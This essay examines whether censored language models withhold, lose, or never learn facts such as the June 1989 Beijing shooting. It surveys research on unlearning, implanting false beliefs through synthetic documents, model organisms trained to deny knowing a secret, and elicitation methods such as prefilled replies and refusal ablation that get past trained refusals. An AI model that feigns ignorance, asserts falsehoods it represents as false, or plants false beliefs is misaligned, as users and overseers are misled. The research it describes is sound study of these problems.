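Packing material can mask a glass's disposition to break. A wrapped glass would not break if struck, but most people would say it is still fragile, which is why someone packed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives this well-known counterexample to a simple definition that Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted, which says that a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck.

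A system prompt that forbids a subject works like the packing. The network has the same parameters with or without the prompt, and it would describe the shooting if the operator deleted the prompt. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) defends the principle that a thing's dispositions depend only on the thing itself and the laws of nature, so exact duplicates must share them. Two copies of one model, one running with the prompt and one without, are duplicates, so both have the disposition to describe the shooting.

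Lewis was mainly interested in dispositions that vanish when tested, which he called finkish. In his example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that toughens it the moment anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile as long as nobody tests it. The spell removes the fragility, whereas packing only keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

A model that withholds information about an event usually still has that knowledge when it denies it. A chat model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so a question about June 1989 cannot destroy what the network learned in pretraining. The case would be different if a company passed sensitive questions to a second model that had never learned about the event, since every test would then reach a network without the knowledge.

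Finks also work in reverse. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that senses when something is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time, so a test would wrongly suggest that the wire had been live all along. A model that searches the web whenever it meets an unfamiliar event would mislead a tester in the same way, because it would describe the shooting correctly using facts it found only after the question. A tester can also get the right result for the wrong reason. Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam who hears someone strike a styrofoam dish and tears it apart. The dish breaks, but not because it was fragile. Likewise, an agreeable model may confirm a shooting only because the question mentioned one.

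The comparison with a packed glass is harder to apply when the developer suppresses a fact by post-training. Post-training changes the model's own parameters, so there is no otherwise identical model without the suppression to compare it with. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can mask its own dispositions. Randolph Clarke thinks it can, and gives an example from his boyhood. In a game of American football, he broke clear of the defenders but dropped the ball before he reached the goal. He was able to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball stopped him.

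Sungho Choi replies that by this reasoning aluminium is disposed to rust. It has the kind of microstructure that makes metals rust, and the only reason it doesn't is that an oxide layer forms on contact with air and protects the metal underneath. Choi finds it absurd to say that aluminium has a masked disposition to rust, and thinks it doesn't have that disposition at all.

If a model never states a fact in ordinary use, its silence doesn't show whether its knowledge is masked, like the fragility of the packed glass, or absent, like fragility in the aluminium. *On Dispositional Masks* points out that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass.

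Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, offers a way to separate the two cases. He argues that "disposed to break when dropped" doesn't identify a single disposition until someone specifies the circumstances. A metallurgist may correctly say that a metal rod is disposed to break at 10 to 20 kelvin but not in her kitchen. Dispositions also vary in strength. A boy might count as disposed to score if he would score in 30% of his attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would do so in 20% of his runs. Two opposed dispositions cannot both be strong in the same circumstances, but they can both be weak.

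On this view, a model that describes the shooting in two conversations out of ten could have a weak disposition to describe it, which a stronger disposition to deny it usually masks. If a model never describes the shooting in ordinary chats, post-training has removed its disposition to do so when a user simply asks. The model may still have a masked disposition to describe the shooting while translating a memoir or correcting a timeline, and then its knowledge is withheld. Researchers who coax facts out of censored models are looking for such circumstances. If the network, as it stands, would not produce the facts in any circumstances, the better comparison is with aluminium.

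### Whether unlearning erases facts or hides them

Developers sometimes want to remove information from a model, such as private data, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons. Filtering it out of the training text and repeating pretraining would cost too much, so they can instead use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove that information and leave the rest intact.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses pretraining by training the model to give a lower probability to each next token in the unwanted text. To protect the model's other knowledge, developers usually add ordinary training on text it should retain, minimising −L(forget) + α·L(retain). L is the pretraining prediction loss on each set of text, and α sets the weight given to the retained text. Another method, RMU, disrupts the network's internal activations as it processes the unwanted text. Developers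 can also train the model on wrong answers.

None of these methods teaches a model to say that it doesn't know. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishable Deletion* that lowering the probability of the right answer doesn't determine which words become more likely, so the model may produce gibberish or make something up. A developer who wants the model to say "I don't know" has to train for it separately, and that training seems to be a poor way to remove knowledge. *PrivUn* (2026) compared 19 methods for unlearning private data, and the variants that train a model to answer "I don't know" failed in every scenario. A fluent claim of ignorance is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the facts.

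The basic dispute is whether unlearning deletes facts or only makes them harder to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of deletion. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose the true date had been 1949, and the model had learned that date instead. If unlearning fully removes the date, the model's final parameters should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), U(θ) is the parameters after unlearning, θ is the parameters before it, and Y is the correct answer.

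Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They assembled sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a whole set, then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining data didn't include those facts, so the model could answer correctly only if the answers were still in its parameters. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, so most of the information had remained in its parameters.

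A tester could try something similar by retraining a Chinese model on frank answers about other suppressed subjects, then checking whether it states the facts about the June 1989 shooting.

The exception was a set of random birthdays for made-up people, which Deeb and Roger taught the model and then made it unlearn. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, retraining brought back less than 35% of the accuracy. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to undo, in which case these results are weak evidence about facts that a model picked up from thousands of web pages. The test can also show that facts remain in the network but not that they are gone, because the network may be hiding each one by a separate mechanism that retraining on other facts doesn't affect.

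The newest work mostly confirms that unlearning is shallow. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models with questions that take more than one step. They cite a model that could no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but could still name the continent his country is on. In their own tests, one method cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 64% on questions that chain facts forwards, but by only 28% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

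Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the facts in three ways. They sampled answers at random (which amounts to asking repeatedly), repeated the key words of the question, and compressed the model by rounding its parameters. Unlearning often moves each parameter by less than one rounding step, so rounding can put the parameters back where they were. The researchers found that existing unlearning methods are vulnerable to such attacks.

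*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, deep unlearning, which requires that nobody can infer the fact from what the model still knows. That makes sense for dangerous information, but it is too strict for deciding whether a model is feigning ignorance. A model that has lost all memory of the shooting might still work out from the later arms embargo that something terrible had happened, and it wouldn't have been hiding anything before then.

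*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that removal can go deeper. Most methods alter the network's middle layers and ignore the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers before the network processes it. The numbers for tokens such as "Hogwarts" carry information about Harry Potter. The new method finds the components of the embeddings shared by words related to a topic and subtracts them, changing at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each topic. The researchers then tried to reteach each topic with a small set of paragraphs about it. On four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy recovered to between 70% and 76% after earlier methods, but only to 35% after the new one.

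If a little retraining brings the facts back, it is unclear whether to call them removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, divides forgetting into levels, with suppressed output at the bottom and weakened internal representations above it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instead classes an answer as concealed if a prompt, a password or some other trigger brings it back without changing the parameters. Otherwise it classes the answer as erased, even if light retraining could restore some of it. Deeb and Roger would say that facts that return after such retraining had only been hidden.

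I(U(θ); Y) = 0, which requires that the parameters retain no information about Y, is the right standard for someone worried about weapons, because anyone who obtains the parameters can retrain them. For feigned ignorance, it is better to count information as erased when no prompt can elicit it, since a model can't pretend to lack information it has no way of using. Someone who spoke Polish until the age of four may have forgotten every word and still relearn it faster than a beginner, but that person isn't hiding any Polish. In practice, nobody can try every prompt, so "erased" only means that no prompt has worked yet. The information may also still be present in the network, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that this is typical of existing methods.

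Retraining can also create the knowledge it is supposed to detect, like Martin's device that makes a dead wire live. Deeb and Roger checked for this by retraining a model that had never seen the made-up birthdays. That model reached only 31% accuracy on the birthdays left out of retraining, so retraining had taught it very little about them.

### Training a model to believe something false

A developer who wants a model to deny an event could also try to make it believe that the event never happened. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this most thoroughly in *Believe It or Not*. They had a language model write tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where a false claim is true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when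 the usual temperature is 350°F.

A model could learn to repeat the claim without believing it, so the researchers checked whether it used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the model directly. In one test, they told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued with it over four turns and pointed out contradictions.

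The trained models mostly used the false claims in all these tasks and kept to them when challenged. Sometimes they tried to persuade the other model that the claims were true. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, trained on the same cake claim, wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues used system prompts written to be as convincing as possible. With these prompts, the model also used the false claim in related tasks, but it often gave the claim up when challenged. A system prompt can therefore produce a convincing false account without changing the model's underlying belief. Truth probes would not have revealed this, because they usually classified the false claim as true in both prompted and trained models.

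The training worked better on more plausible claims. It worked well, for example, on the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022, which contradicts news reports but nothing more basic. It worked less well on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The trained model used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

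The events of June 1989 are probably harder to overwrite in a model than the facts about the golfer, but easier than gravity. A model trained on many accounts of the shooting, the exiles and the annual vigils would have to revise a great deal to believe that nothing happened that night. It would be easier to make it believe that soldiers fired only in self-defence, because that is compatible with most of what it has learned. If so, overwriting is a better explanation for a slanted account than for a flat denial.

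Overwriting a belief can have side effects. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents asserting five false claims. The model's average belief score rose from 10 to 93 out of 100, but its score for general ability and tool use fell from 79 to 64, and it became worse at telling real things from made-up ones. A gentler method, which grafts the belief from one version of a model onto another, reached a belief score of 82 with almost no loss of ability. So a developer could overwrite a belief without causing damage obvious to a tester.

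The difference between withholding and overwriting is clearest in an experiment by Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*. They chose 12 recent facts on which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the truth, and made two sets of training answers for each. For one set, they instructed a model to assert a false outcome and never admit it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false outcome had happened and told the model that it knew this to be true. They then deleted the instructions and trained on only the questions and answers.

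Both kinds of training made the model state the false outcome. To measure what the model represented as true, the researchers used a probe to score true and false statements about each fact. They subtracted the average score of the false statements from that of the true ones, divided the difference by the normal spread of scores, and called the result the surviving belief in the true fact. When the training answers came from the described world, the result was mostly below zero, meaning that the false version had replaced the true one. When the answers came from the bare instruction, more of the true belief survived, and the model was stating something it still represented as false.

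The more of the true belief survived, the more often the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions (the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). For 11 of the 12 facts, the bare instruction led to more such answers than the described world did. If the same held for censorship, worse behavior on unrelated questions might be a sign that a model still believes in an event it was trained to deny. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only 12 facts and did not test censorship. They note that training a model to deflect or withhold is different from training it to contradict what it believes.

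### Facts the model never learned

A model's training text ends on some date, and the model can't have learned about later events unless someone gives it newer text. Some of the claims that Slocum and colleagues used concerned events after that date. When they asked the untrained Llama 3.3 open questions about these events, it declined about half the time, saying that the event was after its knowledge cutoff. Those answers were accurate, because the model did not know about the events.

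When the model did answer, it often chose the false version. The researchers had picked surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria in December 2024, and made up versions in which it had not happened. The made-up versions were more likely given the older information the model had. The model would only be assuming that nothing had changed, though a user who had just read the news might take its answer for a cover-up.

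After training on documents about these events, the models still cited the cutoff in about 20% of cases, even though they now had an account of the event, if a false one. They had presumably learned from earlier post-training to mention the cutoff whenever a question contained a late enough date. If so, a model can wrongly claim ignorance without anyone having wanted it to hide anything. This explanation doesn't work for a question about 1989, but it is a serious alternative to deliberate concealment for any event of the past year or two.

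Censored training text can also leave gaps in what a model knows. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) looked for signs of this in popular Western models, whose developers have no obvious reason to protect the Chinese government. Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that many developers train on, contained pages from 325 of the 326 Chinese state and state-media sites they searched for. The researchers then asked the models the same questions in Simplified characters, used in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording and grammar were identical, so translation could not explain any difference in the answers.

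Every model tested showed some bias. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described farming, music and festivals and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in Traditional characters, it described mass detention and called it genocide.

The same network produced both answers, so this is not absent knowledge in the strict sense. The model seems to have learned what people who write in each script tend to say. It had the information but left it out in one script because of its pretraining, without being told to conceal it. That fits the definition of withheld knowledge, although nobody decided to withhold anything and the model never claimed not to know.

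Researchers can produce real gaps in a model's knowledge on purpose. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the pretraining text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A model trained on this text learns from normal sentences but can't connect a fact with the person it is about. Without documents to consult, the resulting models answered factual questions at close to chance, but they could still use text they were given. With passages from Wikipedia, one scored 63 on a set of trivia questions and declined to answer 17% of the time, compared with 53 and 10% for a matched ordinary model.

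A developer who wanted a model to be truly ignorant of June 1989 could try something similar, and the model's "I have no information" would then be true. This would be hard to do thoroughly, because the software that replaced the names missed 10% to 13% of them, and descriptions can identify people without naming them. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters. A model that had not learned about the shooting could still summarise a newspaper report about it if a user pasted one in, so a model's ability to discuss the event is not evidence that it learned about it in training.

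### Telling the four states apart

Any of the four states can produce the same denial, so a tester has to change the conditions and see how the answers change, as in neutral elicitation. Another such test is light retraining, which Deeb and Roger used. The tester briefly trains the model on other suppressed facts but never on the one in question, because that might teach the model the answer.

No single test separates all the states. Removed and absent knowledge are the hardest to tell apart, because a perfectly removed fact leaves nothing to find. If a model repeats a false account when challenged, its belief may have been overwritten, or post-training may have taught it to stick to its denial whatever the user says. Changing the language is the least reliable test, because withholding, incomplete removal and uneven training text can all make a model answer differently in Chinese and English.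 The table gives the result a tester would expect from each state for the shooting in Beijing. The entries for overwritten belief under a change of language and light retraining are the most speculative.

| Test | Withheld knowledge | Removed knowledge | Overwritten belief | Absent knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated asking | Mostly denials, with an occasional accurate and detailed account | No accurate account, or fragments if the removal was shallow | The same false account nearly every time | Denials, or made-up details that differ between conversations |
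| Neutral elicitation | The accurate account returns | Nothing returns | The false account remains, and the model defends it | Nothing returns |
| Change of language | The facts may appear in a language that post-training covered less | No change, or fragments in languages that unlearning covered less | The false account probably carries over, perhaps less firmly | No change, unless text in the other language covered the event |
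| Light retraining on other suppressed facts | The facts return quickly | Nothing returns if the facts are gone, but hidden facts may return | The false account probably remains | The model does no better than guessing |
| Related questions | Answers about the arms embargo or the exiles take the shooting for granted | Direct questions fail, but some indirect ones may succeed | Answers fit the false account | Answers are vague, or assume that nothing happened |

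## What elicited answers show about knowledge

In January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek released R1, Rager and Bau asked the model what happened at the Tiananmen Square protests (*Auditing AI Bias*, 2025). R1 replied that it was "not sure how to approach this type of question yet" and offered to chat about maths, coding and logic instead. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its working before it answers. Rager and Bau ran the model themselves, started its working with a few words claiming to remember the event, and let it continue. R1 then described students and workers calling for free speech and an end to corruption, a declaration of martial law, and a military crackdown with casualties that it put in the thousands.

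Rager and Bau take this as evidence that the model knew about the protests all along. Their argument, which is the usual one for elicitation, has three premises:

1. Under changed conditions, the model states the fact reliably.
2. The change did not supply the fact.
3. The statement is not a guess.

If all three are true and the model could not look the fact up, it already had the information. Whether having the information counts as knowing it depends on what a belief is, which elicitation alone can't settle.

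The words that Rager and Bau inserted contained none of the details, so the details came from the network. But one reply is no evidence of reliability, and the inserted words made the model start by claiming to remember something. After the same opening, a model may well describe an invented massacre too, so a tester should also try it on a few events that never happened.

Supplying the start of a model's reasoning can also bias what it writes next. When Rager and Bau began R1's reasoning with a claim that training had taught it to avoid sensitive topics, R1 listed seven of them. The question had mentioned only one, the Tiananmen protests. The others included Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China has banned) and Taiwanese independence. In Chinese, the same opening produced a list of five kinds of government or Party misconduct. Rager and Bau say they do not fully understand how such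 lists relate to the model's behaviour. Anyone who has read about Chinese censorship could write a similar list, so R1 may have been guessing what a Chinese model avoids.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested each listed topic separately. They had the model write six requests for help with the topic and answer them, and counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time. They first tried this on Tulu 3 8B, a model whose safety training data are public, and found 31 of the 36 topics that its training covered.

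They then tested DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller relative of R1 that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B further. In 96% of its refusals, the model wrote no reasoning before it answered. The researchers found little support for the idea that it avoids a subject by not thinking about it. The model also skipped its reasoning before short harmless answers and before longer answers that followed the Party line. When they made it skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

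Llama does not censor these subjects and presumably learned about 1989 from Meta's training text. DeepSeek's further training therefore probably caused the refusals, but it evidently left many of the facts intact. Outsiders can rarely trace so clearly how a model came to withhold something.

### Ninety questions on censored subjects

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested elicitation on a much larger scale. They chose 12 subjects, including Tiananmen Square, Xinjiang, Falun Gong and COVID, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 80 questions about each, many of them indirectly worded. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for accuracy from 0 to 100, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept 100 of the lowest-scoring questions, capping the number from any one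 subject. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

The researchers built a list of correct facts by having GPT-4.1-mini, an American model that discusses these subjects freely, answer each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. They kept a claim only if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This left more than 1,500 reference facts. The facts for a question about the symbols people use to remember 4 June 1989, for example, include candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of Tank Man.

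The researchers then collected ten replies to each question under each method from Qwen3-32B and from a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They used Gemini 3 Flash to identify refusals, rate each reply's honesty from 0 to 100, and check whether it stated, omitted or contradicted each reference fact. A fact counted as stated if more of the ten replies stated it than contradicted it, and as contradicted if more contradicted it than stated it. The table gives the percentage of facts stated, then the percentage contradicted.

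| Method | What it changes | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 68.8 / 22.2 | 26.5 / 43.8 |
| Honesty instruction | The system prompt asks for accurate, complete answers | 76.1 / 19.6 | 26.9 / 42.0 |
| Started reply | The tester writes the first words of the answer | 77.4 / 14.7 | 36.7 / 36.2 |
| User's side | The model continues the user's message instead of its own | 53.6 / 21.0 | 18.4 / 20.7 |
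| Plain text | The model continues a document, without the usual chat format | 85.1 / 7.5 | 60.9 / 22.1 |
| Example answers | 16 earlier questions with truthful answers come first | 85.9 / 8.3 | 49.7 / 37.9 |
| Refusal removed | An edit to the network deletes a pattern linked to refusing | 85.7 / 9.0 | 42.5 / 38.0 |
| Steering | The tester adds a pattern linked to accuracy to the activations | 84.9 / 9.9 | 39.5 / 37.0 |
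| Honesty training | The model trains on honest answers about unrelated matters | 77.3 / 16.6 | 73.2 / 20.2 |

Most of the methods helped, but the size of the improvement depended on the model. Honesty training raised the share of facts stated by the smaller model from 26.5% to 73.2%. This training used conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's last reply was honest and the assistant assesses it truthfully. The larger model already stated most of the facts, and four other methods raised its share to about 85%. Both models did worse when they wrote the user's side of the conversation, because their continuations were short or still censored.

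Casademunt and colleagues then tried the plain-text and example-answer methods on three much larger Chinese models. They left out DeepSeek-R1-70B because it produced far fewer falsehoods than the full R1, possibly owing to its Llama origins. A later version of the full R1 stated 26.1% of the facts without help and 92.0% with example answers. With the plain-text method, MiniMax-M2.5 went from 41.3% to 91.7%, and Qwen3.5-397B from 39.5% to 80.5%. The censorship was therefore about as easy to get around in these models as in the smaller ones, and easier in R1.

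### Whether the premises hold

The 73.2% figure counts a fact as stated if the retrained model mentioned it in at least one of ten replies, so it does not measure how reliably the model stated each fact. In a single reply the model stated 52.3% of the facts on average, up from 14.1% before the training, and 37% of its replies still contradicted at least one fact. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each fact. If a model gives the date of the crackdown in nine replies out of ten and the death toll in only one, that is good evidence that it learned the date but much weaker evidence that it learned the toll.

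The choice of questions also limits the result. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that models answered sometimes falsely and sometimes correctly, and a model that sometimes answers correctly probably has at least some of the information. The results may not apply to questions that a model always refuses, though the researchers expect that removing the refusal pattern would easily elicit answers to those. The results are also weak evidence about questions that a model always answers with the same false account, since there is a serious possibility that this account has replaced what the model previously believed.

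Picking the lowest scores out of 960 also selects some questions that scored badly by chance, and the model would do better on those next time without any help. But this can't explain the gains in the table, because the researchers measured the models' unaided performance on fresh replies.

There is strong evidence that the methods did not supply the facts. None of them used material about the censored subjects, and the replies started for the models only reworded the question as the start of a sentence. A question can itself contain a fact, such as that police detained the dissident Liu Xiaobo in late 2008, but the models received the same questions with and without the methods.

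Changing the network directly avoids even the small hints that a prompt may contain. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that deleting an internal signal of political sensitivity disrupted censorship in all four models tested, but only three then answered accurately.

A model could plausibly guess some of the reference facts but not others. Few models would guess that Charter 08, the manifesto that led to Liu's detention, drew on Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. It is much easier to guess that videos of a clash between Hong Kong police and protesters circulated widely on social media, but the study counts both facts equally.

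*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* uses a stricter test for multiple-choice questions. A model counts as knowing an answer only if it picks that answer in every rotation of the options, which with four options would happen by guessing about once in 256 attempts. This test doesn't work for open answers. A better comparison for them would be an equally fluent model that had never learned the facts, like those Cohen and colleagues trained on text without names. Its score would show how many of the 1,500 facts a model can get right by guessing well.

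American models also wrote and checked the reference facts. This hardly matters for names, dates and events, but one reference fact about Hong Kong, that the lack of a transparent investigation "further entrenched public suspicion", is a judgement an honest writer could dispute. A model that disagreed would be marked as contradicting the truth. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97.8% on the same test partly because the facts came from its own answers.

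A more serious objection is that the methods may steer the model towards a persona that gives a different account. In the plain-text method, the document presents a first answer as censored and introduces a more objective one. A model with no view of its own could continue with whatever a critic of China would write, just as it could write a flat-earther's lecture. The larger models often went on to make up further questions, each with a censored answer and an unbiased one. They had clearly learned what both sides say, but this doesn't show which side they take to be right.

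The example answers and the honesty training are less open to this objection, because neither has anything to do with China. In one of two controls, the researchers replaced the truthful examples with random chat, and honesty still rose noticeably. They conclude that the examples work mostly by filling the model's context, perhaps because the effect of the censorship training fades in longer conversations.

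In the second control, they trained the models on Alpaca, a standard set of chat exchanges, and this also made the answers more truthful. When they had a DeepSeek model rewrite Alpaca's answers first, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that the original answers may have pushed the models towards non-Chinese values, which would mean that data with no political purpose had changed the models' persona. That explanation is less plausible for the training that reached 73.2%, because Qwen3-32B wrote the honest answers used in it.

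Researchers can also test a model without having it generate an answer. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to prewritten statements. After a neutral lead-in, a model with 8 billion parameters gave a much higher probability to the statement that China had sent troops against civilian protesters in 1989 than to three false ones, such as that the gathering had ended peacefully. But it gave a higher probability to a false statement than to the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. So a model may withhold one fact about an event and not another, even when nobody asks it a question.

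A persona can explain why a model begins to tell the Western story, but it cannot supply details, such as dates, that the network never learned. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that elicited answers reveal what a model believes, but there is still a good case that the model has the information.

### Models with a planted secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided the problem of undisclosed training text by planting the information themselves. They trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying knowledge of it. These are model organisms, models deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can test methods of detecting it.

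One kind of model learned the user's gender. Its training data never stated the gender, but included 500 personal questions, on subjects such as health, with answers that always suited a woman (or, in a second version, a man). Further examples taught the model to deny that it knew, and when asked, it replied, "I have no information about your gender". Yet on two-option questions whose right answer depended on gender, it did about as well as an untrained copy that the researchers had told the gender. Without that information, the untrained copy did no better than chance, so guessing can't explain the result.

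This model comes closer to the definition of feigned ignorance than most censored models, because it used the fact in its ordinary answers while claiming not to know it. One of the other two kinds gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and the other followed encoded instructions without revealing them.

A smaller model then had to work out each secret from the replies. When Cywiński and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply, or had it write the user's side of the conversation, the smaller model identified the gender and the encoded instructions more than 90% of the time. Almost no method revealed the secret word, because the training had strongly suppressed that English word. The methods worked better when combined with asking for the word in another language. The model kept giving good hints about the word, so it must have had the information throughout, which shows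 that failing to elicit a fact is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked very well on two of these planted secrets and badly on the censored Qwen models, probably because the planted secrets came from a single round of training that taught the denial only in the assistant's replies. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that secrets learned throughout a developer's training may be harder to extract. Their experiments therefore confirm that the argument from elicitation can give the right answer, but they probably make elicitation look easier than it is.

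### Why a false account is harder to see through than a refusal

Suppose a model refuses to discuss the shooting in 99 out of 100 conversations and describes it in the other one. Someone who asks 1,000 times will almost certainly get at least one description, and about ten on average. They will recognise these because the other replies contain no account of the event. But if the model gives the official version 80% of the time and the true one 20%, the same person will get about 800 false accounts and 200 true ones, and asking more times will only make it clearer that the false version is more common.

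Consistency doesn't show which account is true either. Casademunt and colleagues could tell true answers from false ones only because they had their list of reference facts.

*The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers, describes how one of them, who knew nothing about Falun Gong, tried to learn about it by questioning a Qwen3 model. The model called it a cult and gave convincing but invented details, such as a seven-year prison sentence for a Shanghai organiser who had defrauded followers. When he pressed it for an honest view, it said it would not lie and then blamed the harm on Falun Gong itself. He came away thinking Falun Gong was a small, violent group that the government had dealt with through ordinary prosecutions. In fact, it had tens of millions of followers at its peak, and international investigations have documented mass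 detention and torture.

A questioner who already knows the facts can keep rephrasing a question until the model states them. The researchers wanted to know whether elicitation also works when the questioner does not know the facts, so they chose an event that their investigator, another AI model, had not learned about. The event was an attack in Zhuhai on 11 November 2024, in which a man drove into a crowd and killed 35 people.

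Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 first told the researchers there was no credible report of such an attack. It then described one, but wrongly dated it to October and added that the driver had slashed people. In a new conversation, it gave the right date and death toll. When a researcher asked what had happened to the driver, the model insisted that no official information existed. The researchers gave up, assuming it really did not know.

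The AI investigator then wrote the opening of Kimi K2's reply, and Kimi K2 continued it by naming the driver. After a second opening, it correctly stated that China had executed him on 20 January 2025. Neither opening contained the fact that followed, so this is good evidence that the model had learned both facts.

In a later attempt, the investigator put the date, name, death toll and execution into the opening. Kimi K2 repeated them as "verified facts" and added a box truck, a marathon ceremony and a career in the city's housing bureau. The correct details in that reply don't show that the model knew about the event, because the investigator had supplied them. The researchers could check the added details only because they knew the story. They say their investigators usually did worse than this.

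### Models as judges of their own answers

Even if a questioner can't tell which of a model's accounts are true, the model itself may be able to. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its own answers as if another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. They scored its judgments by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of untruthful answers it flagged and the share of truthful answers it accepted. Random guessing would score 50%.

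| Judge | Answers from Qwen3-32B | Answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, told that another model wrote the answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked to admit its own errors | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe trained on unrelated statements | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The censored models judged their own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model did when the question did not present the answers as theirs. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether its last answer contained errors, it answered yes after 52% of its truthful answers but only 21% of its untruthful ones.

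These scores may overstate how much the models know. An answer could count as untruthful because it left out most of the facts, and the question to the judge also covered bias and evasion. A judge can often recognise a slogan or an evasive answer without knowing what happened. The researchers also excluded answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, though their results were similar under stricter and looser definitions. Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded all refusals when they later tested probes on answers about censored Chinese subjects. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* also cites evidence that detectors based on a model's own reports work poorly on kinds of deception they were not built for.

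No elicitation method removed every falsehood. With plain text, the method that worked best on this measure, 17% of Qwen3-32B's replies still contradicted at least one reference fact. The same method reduced R1's rate from 38% to 6%, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 4%. The remaining falsehoods could come from concealment that the method failed to remove, from overwritten beliefs, or from gaps in knowledge that the models filled by guessing. Casademunt and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen model may be more heavily censored or less capable.

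Asking a model to judge its own statements can help separate these explanations. If it rejects a specific false statement it made earlier when that statement seems to come from another model, it probably didn't believe the statement when it made it. If it accepts the statement, its original belief may have been overwritten, it may have no information, or the censorship may also affect its judgements.

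## What a model's internal states show about knowledge

When a censored model judges its own answer, it writes that judgement too, so the training that produced the denial may also distort the judgement. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining what the network computes before it writes anything.

A network converts each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a few dozen layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. After the network processes "Soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing in June 1989", the activations at the last word carry information about the whole sentence. The network uses the final layer's activations to predict the next token, but earlier layers contain a lot of information that may never affect the reply.

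Researchers train a probe to pick out one piece of that information. The most common kind computes p = σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and b, and uses σ to convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. To train a probe for truth, researchers give the language model statements they know to be true or false and record the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones.

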